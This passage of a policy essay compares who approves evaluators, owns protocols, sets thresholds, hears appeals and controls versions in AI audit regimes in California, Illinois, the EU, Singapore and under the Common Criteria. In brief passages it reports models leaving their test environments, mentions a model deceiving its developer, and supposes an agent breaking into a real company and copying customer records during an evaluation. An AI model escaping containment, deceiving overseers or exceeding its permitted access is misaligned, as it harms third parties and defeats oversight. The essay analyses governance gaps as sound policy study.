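The bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. A lenient certifier could have left victims to bear their own losses. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Dropping the defence was a clear improvement, particularly because nobody had shown that the certificates would predict harm.

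The commission version of the bill put a public body in charge of the standards. By the summer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill provided for seven commissioners from business, academia, civil society, workers' representatives and the state. They would have published minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. Each standard would have carried its adoption date, its latest revision date and any information needed to interpret it. The commission would have reviewed the standards at least once a year.

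The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge technical standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process, with public comment and judicial review. The concern about expertise is a good reason not to have commissioners write a hacking test, but a weaker reason to abolish the commission, because the bill let outside experts submit advanced standards for approval and the committee suggested that working groups could draft the rest.

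The amendments of 24 August removed the state standards and the commission, the only public body in California that would have owned standards, interpreted them and dated their revisions. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still thought a framework specific to California was premature. The compromise then passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Senate vote in January had been 31 to 7.

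A federal proposal would go further than the final Californian law. The Assembly committee describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their results and discipline them. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. The center would therefore both approve IVOs and inspect them later, and it would also evaluate AI systems itself.

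### Illinois: required audits without approved auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo audits but does not assign any public body to approve the auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later. California's deadline for setting its IVO criteria is also 1 January 2028, so the first Illinois audits may start before any IVO exists.

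The auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in the Gujarat experiment before the researchers intervened. Nobody has to check the auditor's competence beforehand or inspect its work later.

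The audit covers the company's compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure. The law requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor can check whether it ran the tests it promised, but doesn't have to test a model. The company defines the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and decides on the safeguards. If it breaks its own rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

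Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who couldn't keep copies would have little evidence to show if someone later questioned the report.

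Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law, also receive a redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests but gives them no express right to demand one. In a dispute over the evidence, the enforcing authority could therefore lack passages that the auditor had read.

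The law also provides no appeal against an auditor's finding. A developer can contest a penalty in court. Members of the public can report a serious incident, but the state may decide not to review their reports.

Employees have better protection. Those responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents may report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, the agency or a federal authority, and their employer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates. But the law doesn't list the auditor among the recipients of protected reports. A researcher who told the auditor about a disabled monitoring system might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, so dismissals like those at OpenAI could happen under this law too.

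Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They have 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines are sensible, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The only other qualifying events are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an agent broke into a company's systems during an evaluation and stole a database, that would probably not qualify.

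The developer also controls versions. Its framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The law therefore makes the developer's rule public, but no outsider decides whether the rule is strict enough.

### The European Union: a public body that can test models itself

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It may do so to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a formal alert from a scientific panel. *Article 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the AI Office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

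The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

When the Commission requests access to a model, it specifies the tools, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can demand this access, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors have to negotiate for it. Under the AI Act, a developer that refuses the Commission access faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

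The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This helps keep secret test items from the developer, but in 2026 developers' own logs and alerts were essential for discovering that models had left their test environments. If the Commission has those logs switched off, it needs to monitor the runs itself. The regulation has no procedure for a model that escapes during a Commission test. Developers' separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office doesn't fill this gap, because the developer might not know what had happened.

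The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list, by public tender or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably unavoidable because so few groups can test frontier models. The developer may submit a reasoned objection to an expert, but the Commission decides.

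These rules cover only the European Commission's own evaluations. The Commission is working on separate qualification requirements for evaluators that developers hire under the EU's Code of Practice.

The Commission's evaluations have no standing protocol and therefore no protocol owner. The regulation specifies who gets access and how, but leaves the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring rule to be decided for each evaluation. It also sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Developers that sign the Code define their own risk tiers, so the Commission could consider a risk serious even if the developer had classed it as acceptable.

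The developer's right to be heard is more detailed. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities, if they agree not to share the contents with the developer.

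This arrangement would suit a dispute over the open password file. The developer's outside experts could look for the fault in the logs without revealing the layout of the simulated network to the developer's own staff. But they get access to the Commission's case file only after the preliminary findings, and the developer must reply to the Commission, which wrote those findings. The first independent review comes from the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A small appeal panel that could rescore the runs before a case reaches the courts would be useful.

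In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power can protect the public while the developer prepares its reply.

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and the Commission must hear their views before it closes a case they started. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the information was misleading or the model's risks have changed significantly. The power to reopen cases helps with version control, but only after someone notices the change. The regulation has no list of updates that trigger a new evaluation.

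For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices, the EU AI Act follows the older system of conformity assessment. European standards bodies write the technical standards, national authorities approve independent certifiers called notified bodies, and these certifiers examine certain systems before sale. Certificates expire, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the Act requires an appeal procedure. The EU has therefore assigned responsibility for protocols, appeals and version control more fully for a medical device than for the general-purpose model inside it. However, many high-risk systems do not go to a notified body, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems.

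### Voluntary programmes in Singapore and elsewhere

Singapore has begun by accrediting firms that test AI systems. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the state's media and technology regulator, planned a programme for firms that look for weaknesses in AI products. The programme has since launched, and the foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme* announces the first group of accredited firms.

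The AI Verify Foundation checks a testing firm's technical competence, readiness to operate, finances and good standing. Each accreditation covers a defined scope, according to the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. A hospital that wants its chatbot tested can therefore avoid firms that have never shown they can do such work. But it still needs to know which test the firm will run and what result would be good enough.

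The AIUC-1 assessments that BSI announced in October 2026 start from a standard instead, so a buyer at least knows which requirements apply and that AIUC makes the decision. Both models help companies compare suppliers, but neither can protect outsiders from a developer that declines to take part.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could legally dismiss its auditor after a bad report, despite its commitment.

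### How governments share Common Criteria evaluations

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is the most developed example of governments relying on one another's technical evaluations. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first version in 1998, and around 30 countries now belong.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a secure printer to government offices in several countries. It hires an approved laboratory in Japan, which examines the design and tests the security functions. The Japanese agency IPA reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. A German or Canadian office can then accept the certificate without paying for a second evaluation.

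The members divide the work between joint committees and national bodies. A committee of representatives from all the members runs the arrangement, and a technical board under it develops the criteria and the evaluation method. For some product types, groups of manufacturers, laboratories and government experts write a shared set of security requirements, called a collaborative protection profile. A company can influence a profile but can't write one alone and then certify itself against it.

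Each country that issues certificates has a certification body, usually a government agency or an organisation supervised by one. The certification body approves the laboratories, monitors their evaluations and makes the final decision. Laboratories normally also need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. In the United States, a programme at NIST accredits laboratories, and a partnership managed by the National Security Agency issues the certificates.

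Before a country can issue certificates that other members recognise, experts from existing members follow its certification body through real evaluations, a process known as shadow certification. They repeat such checks periodically. A country can also join as a consumer, which accepts certificates without issuing any. The United Kingdom moved to this role in 2019 after years as an issuer.

A manufacturer that disputes a decision complains to the national certification body, and governments that disagree with one another can take the dispute to the joint committee. The certification body also decides whether an updated product can keep its certificate. The joint committee decides when a new edition of the criteria replaces an old one.

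Members can refuse to recognise a certificate for reasons of national security, and recognising one doesn't oblige them to buy the product. In 2014 they narrowed the arrangement, which had covered evaluations up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. It now generally covers only the first two, unless the product follows a collaborative profile. A smaller group of European governments continued to recognise one another's certificates at higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, for which their laboratories had worked out common methods.

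After 16 years of working together, the full membership would accept the deeper evaluations only where it had already agreed in detail on what to test. Countries that want to recognise each other's AI evaluations should probably begin with one narrow test, because a general promise to trust each other's institutes would cover methods that don't yet match.

### What this suggests for AI evaluations

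Governments could recognise each other's measurements without recognising the decisions based on them. A foreign regulator might accept that a model completed three of ten runs on edition 2 of the institute's test, then apply its own threshold and decision rule. The regulator would save the cost of testing, and its own legislature would still decide how much risk its citizens should bear. This requires a common protocol, shared rules for recording versions, and some way to check foreign evaluators, such as having them all test the same reference models.

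The International Network already publishes guidance for its ten members and could develop the common protocol. It has no power to license evaluators or check members' work, so it would need something like the CCRA's committees.

Recognition would also let developers look for the easiest or luckiest test. Suppose five countries each clear a model that completes no more than one of ten runs, and each accepts the others' clearances. A model with a true completion rate of 30% would have about a 15% chance of clearance in any one country. If its developer could try all five and show only the best result, the chance of at least one clearance would rise to about 55% (1 − 0.85⁵).

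If the five countries pooled their runs, the same model would have to complete nine or fewer of 50 to stay below 20%, which would happen only about 4% of the time. Recognition can therefore make the evidence much better or much worse, depending on who sees the failed attempts. Developers should have to register each test before it starts, and every member should receive the result.

Some state and EU laws already take steps toward mutual recognition. Illinois may designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of its own, if those rules include equivalent audits and incident reporting. California's agency should let companies reuse similar audits where practicable. The AI Act allows certifiers from a non-EU country to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with that country. None of these provisions creates a common test, so officials would first have to decide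 what counts as equivalent.

The comparison with the Common Criteria fails in several ways. Under that scheme, a printer's manufacturer describes what the printer should protect, and the laboratory checks the printer against that description. A frontier model may have abilities its developer never intended or noticed, so the evaluator has to search for them, and two competent evaluators can find different ones.

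Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for Common Criteria ones. The Common Criteria are public, and a laboratory can show a foreign certification body how it tested a printer without revealing much that is dangerous. A test of whether a model can attack power stations might contain working methods of attack. Governments may refuse to share such a test even with allies, whose evaluators then couldn't reproduce it.

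Mistakes also harm different people in the two cases. A government that wrongly accepts a printer's certificate mostly endangers its own offices and can stop buying the printer. A country that wrongly clears an AI model may endanger people everywhere, including in countries that never recognised the result. This gives members of an AI scheme a reason to check each other's work more closely than the CCRA requires.

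Finally, the membership would be lopsided. Many countries make IT products and have laboratories to test them, whereas a few American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models. China has never joined the CCRA. An AI arrangement without China could still save its members much duplicated work, but it would leave out several leading developers. Other members might also worry that the United States would be lenient towards its own companies, which have far more at stake than a printer manufacturer does.

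### The arrangements compared

In the table, "not assigned" means that the arrangement gives the job to no particular body.

| Function | California, SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU evaluations of general-purpose models | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving evaluators | Government Operations Agency | Not assigned; the developer chooses its auditor | Commission | National certification body |
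| Owning the protocol | Not assigned; each IVO proposes its methods | Not assigned | Not assigned; the Commission arranges each evaluation | Joint committees |
| Setting the threshold | Not assigned | Developer | Commission, case by case; developers set their own tiers under the Code | Joint groups for shared profiles; buyers decide what they require |
| Making the determination | Not assigned | Developer; the auditor reports on compliance | Commission | National certification body |
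| Hearing appeals and complaints | Not assigned, except misconduct reports under AB 1405 | Not assigned for audit findings; state authorities receive staff reports | Commission, then the EU courts | National certification body; joint committee for disputes between governments |
| Handling incidents during tests | Not assigned | Developer, which reports the gravest to the state | Not assigned for the Commission's own tests | Not assigned for products that attack outsiders |
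| Controlling versions | Not assigned | Developer | Not assigned; the Commission may reopen a case | Joint committees for the criteria, certification body for products |

For Singapore's programme, the AI Verify Foundation would go in the first row. AIUC owns the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors and decides who gets a certificate.

The Common Criteria cover nearly every row of the table, but they took decades to develop. Among the AI laws, the Illinois law gives most of the functions to the developer, while the EU law gives the Commission most of the powers it has assigned so far. The same result from the invented scheme would therefore lead to quite different outcomes in Illinois and the EU.

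### The example under the Illinois law

Suppose the model that completed three of its ten runs belongs to a large developer in 2028 whose framework requires extra safeguards only at 40%. The regulator's 20% threshold would not be binding under the Illinois law. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and could truthfully report that it had.

If the developer had chosen 20% itself and then ignored the result, it would have broken its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the audit happens only once a year, so the auditor might not learn of a May test until the following spring, and the public summary could appear a month after the developer received the report. By then, customers might have used the model for almost a year.

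If the developer argued that two completions relied on the open password file, it could decide the matter itself. The auditor might criticise the decision if the framework had a rule on disputed runs. The institute could repair the network, but it couldn't make the developer repeat the test or even use the new edition.

Suppose the model had also broken into a real company during one run and copied its customer records. Unless the break-in caused deaths, injuries or enormous damage, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state under this law. The developer might have duties under other laws, such as those on data breaches, but the institute couldn't use those laws to decide whether the run still counted.

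### The example under the EU rules

In the EU, the AI Office could ask for the same model with its cyberattack filters off and appoint an expert to run the test. The Office would look closely at the invented evaluator's contracts with developers and might prefer another expert. The developer would have to provide access by the deadline, even if it thought its own tests were sufficient.

The expert would report three completions in ten runs. The Commission would then have to decide whether this raised a serious and substantiated concern. It has no published decision rule for this, so one official could reasonably ask for safeguards and another for more runs. If the Commission was concerned, it could request safeguards even though the developer's own framework allowed release.

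If the Commission also considered a fine, the developer would have at least 21 days to argue that two of the completions were invalid. Its outside experts could inspect the logs. If they found the password file, the Commission could correct the finding, but it wouldn't have to warn other users of the same test.

If the developer then updated the model but kept its name, the old result wouldn't expire, and the Commission would have to notice the update and decide whether to test again. The regulation has a larger gap for a model that escapes during the test, because it doesn't assign anyone to stop the run or notify any victim.

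The Commission could fill several of these gaps without a new law. Article 92 doesn't prevent it from adopting the institute's protocol, publishing a decision rule before the next evaluation, or writing the duties to stop a run and notify victims into its experts' contracts.
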